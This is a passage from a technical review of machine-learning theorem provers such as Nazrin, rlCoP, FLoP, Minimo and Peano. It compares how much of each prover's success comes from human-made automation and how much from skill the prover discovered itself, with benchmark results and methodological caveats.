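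It is also uncertain whether automation was actually off. Li describes listing the available tactics in the prompt and passing the model's code directly to Lean, but doesn't describe a filter to reject other tactics. A model could therefore have written `simp` with a list of lemmas from the prompt, and Lean might well have accepted the proof. The experiment used Lean 4.27, which also includes `grind`. Counting the tactics in the successful proofs would show how many proofs used only basic ones.

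The game would suit a proper ablation. Once players have proved the usual laws of addition and multiplication, an experimenter could register the game's numbers as a type that obeys those laws, and `ring` would work on them. The same prover could then attempt the later levels with and without `ring`. The experiment would have to exclude the earlier levels, because the task there is to prove the laws that `ring` needs.

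### Atomic tactics

Nazrin doesn't have to enforce a ban on `simp` or `omega` because its network can only choose from a fixed set of *atomic tactics*, which includes neither. Aniva and colleagues call a set of tactics atomic if it allows only finitely many choices at each goal and can still prove every theorem provable in Lean. `simp` doesn't qualify because a call can list any number of lemmas, so the number of possible calls has no limit.

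The set can prove everything because Lean builds its proof terms from a few kinds of expression, such as functions and applications of a function to an argument, and the set covers each kind. These are some of its members:

| Atomic tactic | What it does |
|---|---|
| `intro` | Introduces a variable or an assumption |
| `apply`, `exact` | Use one theorem or assumption |
| `cases`, `induction` | Split a goal into cases |
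| `rewritePos` | Applies one equation at one chosen place |
| `generalizeAt` | Replaces one chosen expression with a new variable |
| `rfl`, `assumption`, `contradiction` | Close goals that are immediate |
| `decide` | Settles a statement by computation |

Some of these steps are smaller than the ones in the Natural Number Game. Lean's `rw` searches the goal for a place where an equation applies, but with `rewritePos` the network must choose the place. If the goal is g(a) = f(a) and an assumption is a = b + 1, the network has to pick which a to replace.

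Not all atomic tactics are basic, however. `decide` runs a decision procedure, and the second rung of the ladder described earlier would ban it. Nazrin also tries `intro` and the tactics that close a goal, including `decide`, before it queries the network. This fixed script handles the easiest goals, and a strict test of basic tactics would require removing `decide` from it.

### Converting library proofs

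Aniva and colleagues needed proofs made of atomic tactics to train Nazrin, but few people write proofs that way. So they wrote a program that converts existing proofs, a process they call *atomization*. The program starts from the finished proof term and works inwards, at each step choosing a tactic to match the outermost part of the term.

Take the statement that p ∧ q implies q ∧ p. One proof term for it is `fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)`. Given a proof h of "p and q", it takes the right half, then the left half, and joins them in that order. The conversion goes as follows:

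| Goal | Outermost part of the term | Atomic tactic |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q → q ∧ p | `fun h => …` | `intro` |
| q ∧ p | `And.intro … …` | `apply And.intro` |
| q | `And.right h` | `apply And.right` |
| ?a ∧ q | `h` | `exact h` |

`apply And.intro` also leaves the goal p, which takes two similar steps with `And.left`. In the last row, ?a stands for a statement not yet determined. `exact h` sets it to p, because h is a proof of p ∧ q.

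Unknowns like ?a are the main difficulty for the conversion. People writing proofs often state a choice before the reader can see the reason for it. For example, a textbook proof about limits may begin by naming a small number δ that its author found only after working through the inequalities that follow. The program tries to postpone such choices by working first on the goals that mention the unknown, since solving those may determine its value. The network then learns from steps in an order that a prover could have discovered.

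The program also has to unfold automation before conversion. It replaces the helper lemmas that `simp` creates with their contents, so a single `simp` call in the library can become many small rewrites.

Nazrin can therefore learn from automation it can't call. When a library author wrote `simp`, the simplifier chose the rewrites using lemmas people had tagged for it, and the network learned to imitate those rewrites. GPT-f learned arithmetic in Metamath in much the same way.

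Atomization might also help measure how much of a prover's proof is automation. A count of atomic steps would distinguish a `linarith` call that restates an assumption from one that does a page of algebra, which a raw count of calls would not. Aniva and colleagues similarly propose measuring difficulty by the length of the converted proof, because a proof can look short when its tactic calls are long. Counting atomic steps would still miss most of the work done by `decide`, which is a single atomic step, and would count routine algebra as heavily as the idea that made it possible.

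### Nazrin's results

Aniva and colleagues ran the conversion on 170,180 theorems from Lean's standard library and Mathlib, with a limit of 3,000 steps per proof. It succeeded for about 99,000 (58%). Arithmetic tactics can produce very long proof terms, so the failures may include many of the theorems for which automation matters most.

The researchers divided the standard library into two slices and Mathlib into ten, then trained the network on one slice and tested it on the next. It proved 57% of a random sample of theorems from the second slice of the standard library. After training on the third slice of Mathlib, it proved 34% on the fourth. The network started from random weights. It had 1.5 million parameters for the standard library and 11 million for Mathlib, small enough to run on an ordinary computer without a graphics card.

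These scores may overstate the prover's ability, because the test slices may contain only theorems with a known atomic proof. The twelve slices of about 10,000 theorems each total about 120,000, which is closer to the 99,000 converted theorems than to the full 170,180. TacticZero's benchmark had a similar bias.

For comparison, the researchers ran `aesop` and `grind` on a sample from the same Mathlib slice, with 15 seconds per theorem for each method. Nazrin proved some theorems that `aesop` couldn't and some that `grind` couldn't. The paper plots the individual theorems but gives no totals for the two tactics, so it doesn't establish which method proves the most.

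Nazrin and `aesop` also had what the researchers call perfect premise selection, which presumably means they received the lemmas used in the library proof. `grind` did not, and the researchers acknowledge that this put it at a disadvantage. Nazrin would probably prove fewer theorems if it had to find its own lemmas. Some of its advantage over `aesop` and `grind` may come from induction, which Nazrin can start but they don't normally attempt.

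Nazrin did worst on theorems whose converted proofs are long or have many goals that share unknowns. The conversion itself adds some of these unknowns, because it uses special tactics that leave more of them open when Lean's usual matching would fill in the wrong value. A failure on such a theorem may therefore reflect an awkward set of actions more than a lack of mathematical skill.

Nazrin's network receives each goal as a graph of how the symbols relate, without variable names, so a formula in x and the same formula in y produce the same graph. Nazrin therefore can't depend on variable names, whereas Li had to scramble names to find out whether models depended on them. The network does learn a separate representation for each theorem and definition in its training data, and it computes representations for new ones from their structure.

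All of Nazrin's success is inherited skill. The network learned only by imitating converted library proofs, so its 34% is closest to U(off), the score of a prover without automation before reinforcement learning. Aniva and colleagues point out that a finite set of actions makes many classical reinforcement-learning methods usable again. If Nazrin then trained on its own successful proofs, with `decide` removed and the same premises available, any gain on new theorems beyond what extra imitation would bring could count as discovered skill.

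## Reinforcement learning from primitive rules: rlCoP, Peano and Minimo

Nazrin learned to choose elementary steps by imitating library proofs. Other provers also work with elementary steps but learn from their own attempts. They have little or no automation to inherit, so they can improve only by choosing steps better or by combining them into larger ones.

### rlCoP and the connection calculus

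In an early large-scale experiment, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, trained a prover called rlCoP without human proofs. It uses the *connection calculus*, which proves a statement by showing that its negation contradicts the axioms. The axioms and the negated statement become *clauses*, lists of alternatives of which at least one must be true. Suppose the prover has to show that 2 is reachable:

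1. 0 is reachable.
2. x is not reachable, or x + 1 is reachable.
3. 2 is not reachable (the negated statement).

The prover starts from clause 3 and searches for a clause containing the opposite claim. Clause 2 with x = 1 offers two alternatives, either that 1 is not reachable or that 2 is reachable. Clause 3 rules out the second, so 1 must not be reachable. Using clause 2 again with x = 0 shows that 0 is not reachable either, which contradicts clause 1. No alternatives remain, so the proof is complete.

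The prover chooses the clauses, and a matching procedure called *unification* works out the values of x. In Metamath, GPT-f often had to write such expressions itself.

Even on this small problem, a prover that starts from clause 1 can go from 0 to 1 to 2 and, if it doesn't stop there, continue forever. The baseline prover, mlCoP, avoids this by trying all short proofs before longer ones. rlCoP has no such rule and has to learn which steps to avoid.

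At each point in a proof, rlCoP makes 2,000 trial runs, commits to one step, and repeats the process from there. During a trial run it takes the step i with the highest score:

w_i / n_i + c p_i √(ln N / n_i)

Here n_i is the number of earlier runs that took the step, w_i is their total reward, N is the number of runs that passed through the current position, p_i is a learned estimate of how promising the step is, and c is a constant set to 2. Suppose N is 100. One step has an average reward of 0.5 over 60 runs and a p_i of 0.3, so it scores about 0.67. Another has an average reward of 0.2 over 5 runs and a p_i of 0.6, so it scores about 1.35. The search tries the second step next because it looks promising and has been tried in few runs.

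rlCoP learns p_i from how often its searches took each step. It also learns to estimate the reward for an unfinished proof, based on which earlier searches succeeded. Before training, all steps have the same p_i, and a simple formula favours partial proofs with fewer open goals.

Kaliszyk and colleagues took 32,524 problems from the Mizar Mathematical Library, a large collection of formal mathematics. They trained rlCoP on 29,272 of them and tested it on the other 3,252, with a limit of 200,000 inferences per problem.

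| Prover | Test problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 431 | 13.3% |
| rlCoP before training | 804 | 24.7% |
| mlCoP | 1,143 | 35.1% |
| rlCoP after training | 1,624 | 49.9% |

The trained prover solved 42.1% more problems than mlCoP. S(off, off) − U(off) is about 25 points, more than twice the gain of HyperTree Proof Search in Metamath, although the problems are different. The 1,624 figure comes from the best of ten training rounds, but the prover solved 1,621 problems in the last round, so choosing the best round made little difference.

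Limiting inferences rather than time favours rlCoP, because its guided steps take about four times as long as mlCoP's. But extra time would not have let mlCoP match rlCoP. Even with 4 million inferences per problem, 20 times the limit, mlCoP solved only 42.9% of the full collection.

Most of rlCoP's improvement came from learning which step to take. On a smaller set of 2,003 problems, which it also trained on, rlCoP solved 770 before training. Its best result rose to 856 when it learned only to estimate rewards, 1,087 when it learned only to choose steps, and 1,235 when it learned both. In GPT-f, by contrast, most of the gain came from learning to judge goals.

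### Arithmetic in thousands of steps

*Towards Finding Longer Proofs* (Zombori, Csiszárik et al., 2019) uses the same calculus for elementary arithmetic. Its axioms represent 3 as s(s(s(0))), where s means "the number after", and define addition and multiplication one unit at a time. Proving that ((8 + 5) × 8) × 5 = 520 from these axioms takes over 16,000 steps, whereas Lean's `norm_num` can prove it in one call.

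Once their prover, FLoP, finds a proof, it practises from a position near the end of that proof and moves the starting point back as it improves. For the first test, it trained only on 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 × 1 = 1, without example proofs. It then proved all 1,800 test statements about sums and products of two numbers below 30, in proofs that averaged about 360 steps. FLoP had in effect learned a small arithmetic procedure of the kind people usually program into a tactic. The procedure is simple, though, since Zombori and colleagues note that a good fixed order of preference among the steps is enough for these problems.

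They compared FLoP with rlCoP and several human-designed provers on three sets of problems.

| Prover | One sum or product | Value of a longer expression | Equality of two expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| leanCoP | 22% | 14% | 1% |
| Vampire | 60% | 40% | 34% |
| E, standard automatic mode | 60% | 39% | 28% |
| E, trying several strategies | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| rlCoP | 86% | 74% | 41% |
| FLoP | 100% | 84% | 51% |

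E's perfect scores came from its built-in rewriting. One of its strategies used the axioms as left-to-right rules, which reduced both sides of each equation to the same number without search. Zombori and colleagues then disabled this rewriting by replacing the equals sign with an ordinary relation that had the same axioms. E's score on the simplest problems fell from 100% to 54%. This is a small ablation of automation in a human-designed prover, similar to how the Natural Number Game's own number type stops `omega` from working.

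Without the rewriting, E did worse than FLoP, but for each problem FLoP had 100 attempts of up to 60 seconds, while E had 60 seconds in total. On this narrow family of problems, training could largely replace a human-made procedure, but it needed more search.

Practising on short proofs could also hurt. One way to prove that (1 + 1) + (2 × 2) = (0 + 2) + 4 is to compute both sides. A shorter way is to match 1 + 1 with 0 + 2 and 2 × 2 with 4, but this doesn't work for most equations. Because FLoP learned such shortcuts when it practised backwards from its own proofs, it solved an average of only 3% of the hardest set, compared with 47% without that practice.

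In *Guiding an Automated Theorem Prover with Neural Rewriting*, Piepenbrock, Heskes and colleagues trained a network to evaluate similar expressions one rewrite at a time. Their method, 3SIL, keeps the shortest solution found for each problem and trains the network to imitate it, giving every solved problem equal weight. The network solved nearly all new problems of low and medium difficulty, but only 77% of the hardest ones. Four standard reinforcement-learning methods never got past the second of about a dozen training levels. Piepenbrock and colleagues attribute this to rare rewards, which can also hinder a prover retrained without automation.

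They also applied 3SIL to theorems about *loops*, algebraic structures like groups in which (xy)z need not equal x(yz). Two million random attempts produced about 300 proofs, enough to start training. The trained prover solved 70.2% of 354 new theorems within 60 seconds each. It beat the specialised prover Waldmeister, which solved 65.5%, but was well behind two other human-made provers. Prover9 solved 83.3%, and Twee, also specialised, failed on only one theorem.

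### Minimo: inventing problems to learn from

rlCoP, FLoP and 3SIL all practised on problems that people had supplied. Minimo, which Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced, invents its own. It starts with a randomly initialised network of about 8.5 million parameters and a short list of axioms. For arithmetic, these are two rules for addition, two for multiplication and the principle of induction, in addition to basic rules for equality.

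A randomly initialized network would almost never write a well-formed statement, so Minimo masks every symbol that can't continue one. For example, only an expression for a number can follow "n +". The resulting statement is always well formed, but it may be false.

In each of five rounds, Minimo proposes 200 conjectures and tries to prove them with a Monte Carlo search similar to rlCoP's. It measures the difficulty of a proved conjecture by how unlikely the proof was under the current network. The least likely 10% of proofs count as hard, the most likely 50% as trivial and the rest as easy, so what counts as hard changes as the prover improves. The network also learns to write conjectures of a requested difficulty, so Minimo can request hard ones in the next round.

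At first Minimo proves only 10 to 20% of its conjectures, but it also learns from failed searches. An attempt to prove the false statement 2 + 1 = 0 may produce a proof that 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo treats that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal, a technique known as *hindsight relabelling*. One search can provide hundreds of true statements with proofs. When Poesia and colleagues turned relabelling off, Minimo drifted towards easy conjectures and kept making them.

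The proofs of its conjectures became longer during training:

| Subject | Average steps, early | Average steps, late | Longest proof, early | Longest proof, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

Minimo's proofs of its own problems could have grown longer just because the problems became more cluttered, so Poesia and colleagues also tested it on propositional logic theorems from a textbook by Stephen Kleene and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game. Minimo had not trained on either set, and its success rate on both rose during training. Only the final version proved that succ(n) + m = succ(n + m). Its proof uses induction on m, and the second case takes 12 steps, compared with 7 in a human-written proof.

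This is good evidence of discovered skill, since the prover had no human proofs, automation tactics or human-made practice problems. But ten levels is a very small test, and one of them requires only proving that an expression equals itself.

Minimo also cannot reuse a theorem after proving it, so every proof starts from the axioms. Poesia and colleagues point out that proofs can be exponentially longer without lemmas. Minimo's harder conjectures therefore tend to be longer rather than deeper. Its hardest conjecture about groups was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element. The Lean prover STP can use Mathlib's lemmas for its own conjectures, but it starts from a pretrained language model and has Lean's automation available.

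### Peano: turning solutions into tactics

Ablations measure what a prover loses without automation. Another test is whether a prover that starts without automation builds its own tactics. If it does, and those tactics help it solve problems it couldn't solve before, their contents are discovered rather than inherited.

Poesia and Goodman (2022), in *Peano*, ran an experiment of this kind in the environment that Minimo later used. The environment, also called Peano, lists a finite number of valid steps at each point, and the prover picks one. The problems came from five sections of an algebra course on the teaching website Khan Academy. To solve x + 5 = 8, the prover needs nine steps:

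```
1. (x + 5) - 5 = 8 - 5         subtract 5 from both sides
2. (x + 5) - 5 = x + (5 - 5)   regroup
3. x + (5 - 5) = 8 - 5         rewrite using 2
4. 5 - 5 = 0                   calculate
5. x + 0 = 8 - 5               rewrite using 4
6. x + 0 = x                   remove zero
7. x = 8 - 5                   rewrite using 6
8. 8 - 5 = 3                   calculate
9. x = 3                       rewrite using 8
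```

A prover choosing at random would find a solution of this kind about once in 10¹² attempts. After training, the prover solved all the problems in the first two sections, whose solutions take up to six steps. In the three sections on equations, it solved only trivial cases such as x + 0 = k.

Poesia and Goodman then let the prover build tactics from its own solutions. A program compares pairs of equally long step sequences and, if both use the same actions, replaces the parts that differ with parameters. Steps 4 and 5 above match steps 8 and 9, so the program turns them into a tactic that calculates the value of p and uses the result to rewrite q. It prioritises tactics that would save the most steps. A two-step tactic saves one step each time it applies, and a four-step tactic saves three.

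Tactics can call earlier tactics, so solutions can keep getting shorter. Combining each calculation or rule with the rewrite that follows it reduces the nine steps to five. A further tactic could combine regrouping, calculating and removing zero, which would leave three steps: subtract 5, simplify the left side and simplify the right. After learning 18 tactics, the prover solved an equation of this type in three steps. Choosing actions at random would now find that solution about once in 800,000 attempts, over a million times more often than before.

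The prover that could form tactics learned to solve every problem in all five sections. The version without this ability had the same problems and axioms, so the comparison isolates the effect of forming tactics fairly well. Later tactics depend on earlier ones, and Poesia and Goodman used these dependencies to order the problems. Their order largely agreed with Khan Academy's, and a new prover that followed it learned considerably faster.

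The prover therefore built a modest form of automation. It discovered which combinations of steps were worth keeping, but people designed the method for finding repeated sequences. Its tactics can't repeat a step until nothing changes, as `simp` does, or choose between cases. The test problems came from the same 17 templates as the training problems, with different numbers, so the experiment shows that the tactics work for new numbers but not that they help with new kinds of equation.

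### Tactics mined from human proofs

Xin, Xin and colleagues (2025) brought tactic formation to the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) in *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving*. Their tool, TacMiner, records which steps depend on the results of others, so it can find a common pattern even when unrelated steps separate its parts. Peano's method would miss such a pattern because it only finds patterns in consecutive steps.

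Xin and colleagues gave the tactics to Copra, an existing prover that uses a general-purpose language model, here GPT-4o. The prompt contained each tactic's definition and an example of its use.

| Tactics available to Copra | Theorems proved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Built-in tactics only | 11 |
| Built-in tactics and tactics from Peano's method | 18 |
| Built-in tactics and tactics from TacMiner | 30 |

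Chance can't easily explain differences this large, but the selection of theorems favoured TacMiner. Xin and colleagues kept only theorems whose existing proofs could use at least one TacMiner tactic. They also don't report keeping the proofs they mined separate from the proofs of the 50 theorems, so some tactics may have come from the proofs of those same theorems.

More importantly, both sets of tactics came from human-written proofs in a textbook, the verified compiler CompCert, a library for large numbers and several formal systems for reasoning about programs. The 18 and the 30 therefore measure inherited skill in a more convenient form. Some of the mined tactics also contain Rocq's own automation. For example, one splits a goal into two cases and calls `auto` on the second.

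The experiment does suggest that suitable compound tactics can greatly change what the same language model proves. To test for discovery, an experimenter could run TacMiner on proofs that a prover found by itself after training without automation. If the resulting tactics helped it prove new theorems, and equally long sequences chosen at random from its proofs did not, the prover would have passed a test like Peano's in a much richer setting.

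### What these provers still inherit

Removing automation tactics leaves other human contributions in place.

| Prover | Human-made parts that remain |
|---|---|
| rlCoP | The calculus and its unification; problems that other automatic provers had solved; hand-made descriptions of formulas |
| FLoP | The same calculus; arithmetic axioms and training problems; hand-made descriptions of formulas |
| 3SIL, on loops | Theorems from earlier work with Prover9; lemmas that people had chosen as rewriting rules |
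| Peano | Axioms suited to school algebra; calculation with numbers; problem templates; the method for forming tactics |
| Minimo | Axioms, with instructions for using them forwards or backwards; the method for writing valid conjectures |

Some of these parts save a prover many steps. Peano's calculation step finds 8 − 5 = 3 at once, whereas FLoP has to build such results one unit at a time. Stronger automatic provers with generous time limits had already solved all of rlCoP's problems, so its 49.9%, like TacticZero's score, is a share of theorems that automation could already prove. The hand-made descriptions can also hinder a prover. FLoP's descriptions originally ignored the order of a function's arguments, so A = B and B = A looked identical even though they required different steps.

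It is hard to predict from these results how a large Lean prover would do without automation. It would still have its pretraining and Mathlib's lemmas, so it wouldn't have to start from random attempts. But Mathlib would also give it far more possible steps to choose from. Poesia and colleagues warn that listing every valid step, as Peano does, becomes too slow with a large library, and suggest that a prover would need to learn which premises to consider.

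Competition problems are also less repetitive than addition. Addition repeats the same few steps, so a prover can learn a useful procedure from very small examples. A competition inequality may need `nlinarith` to find the right products of several facts, and those products differ from one problem to the next. None of these experiments tested whether a prover could learn a substitute for this kind of search from its own proofs.
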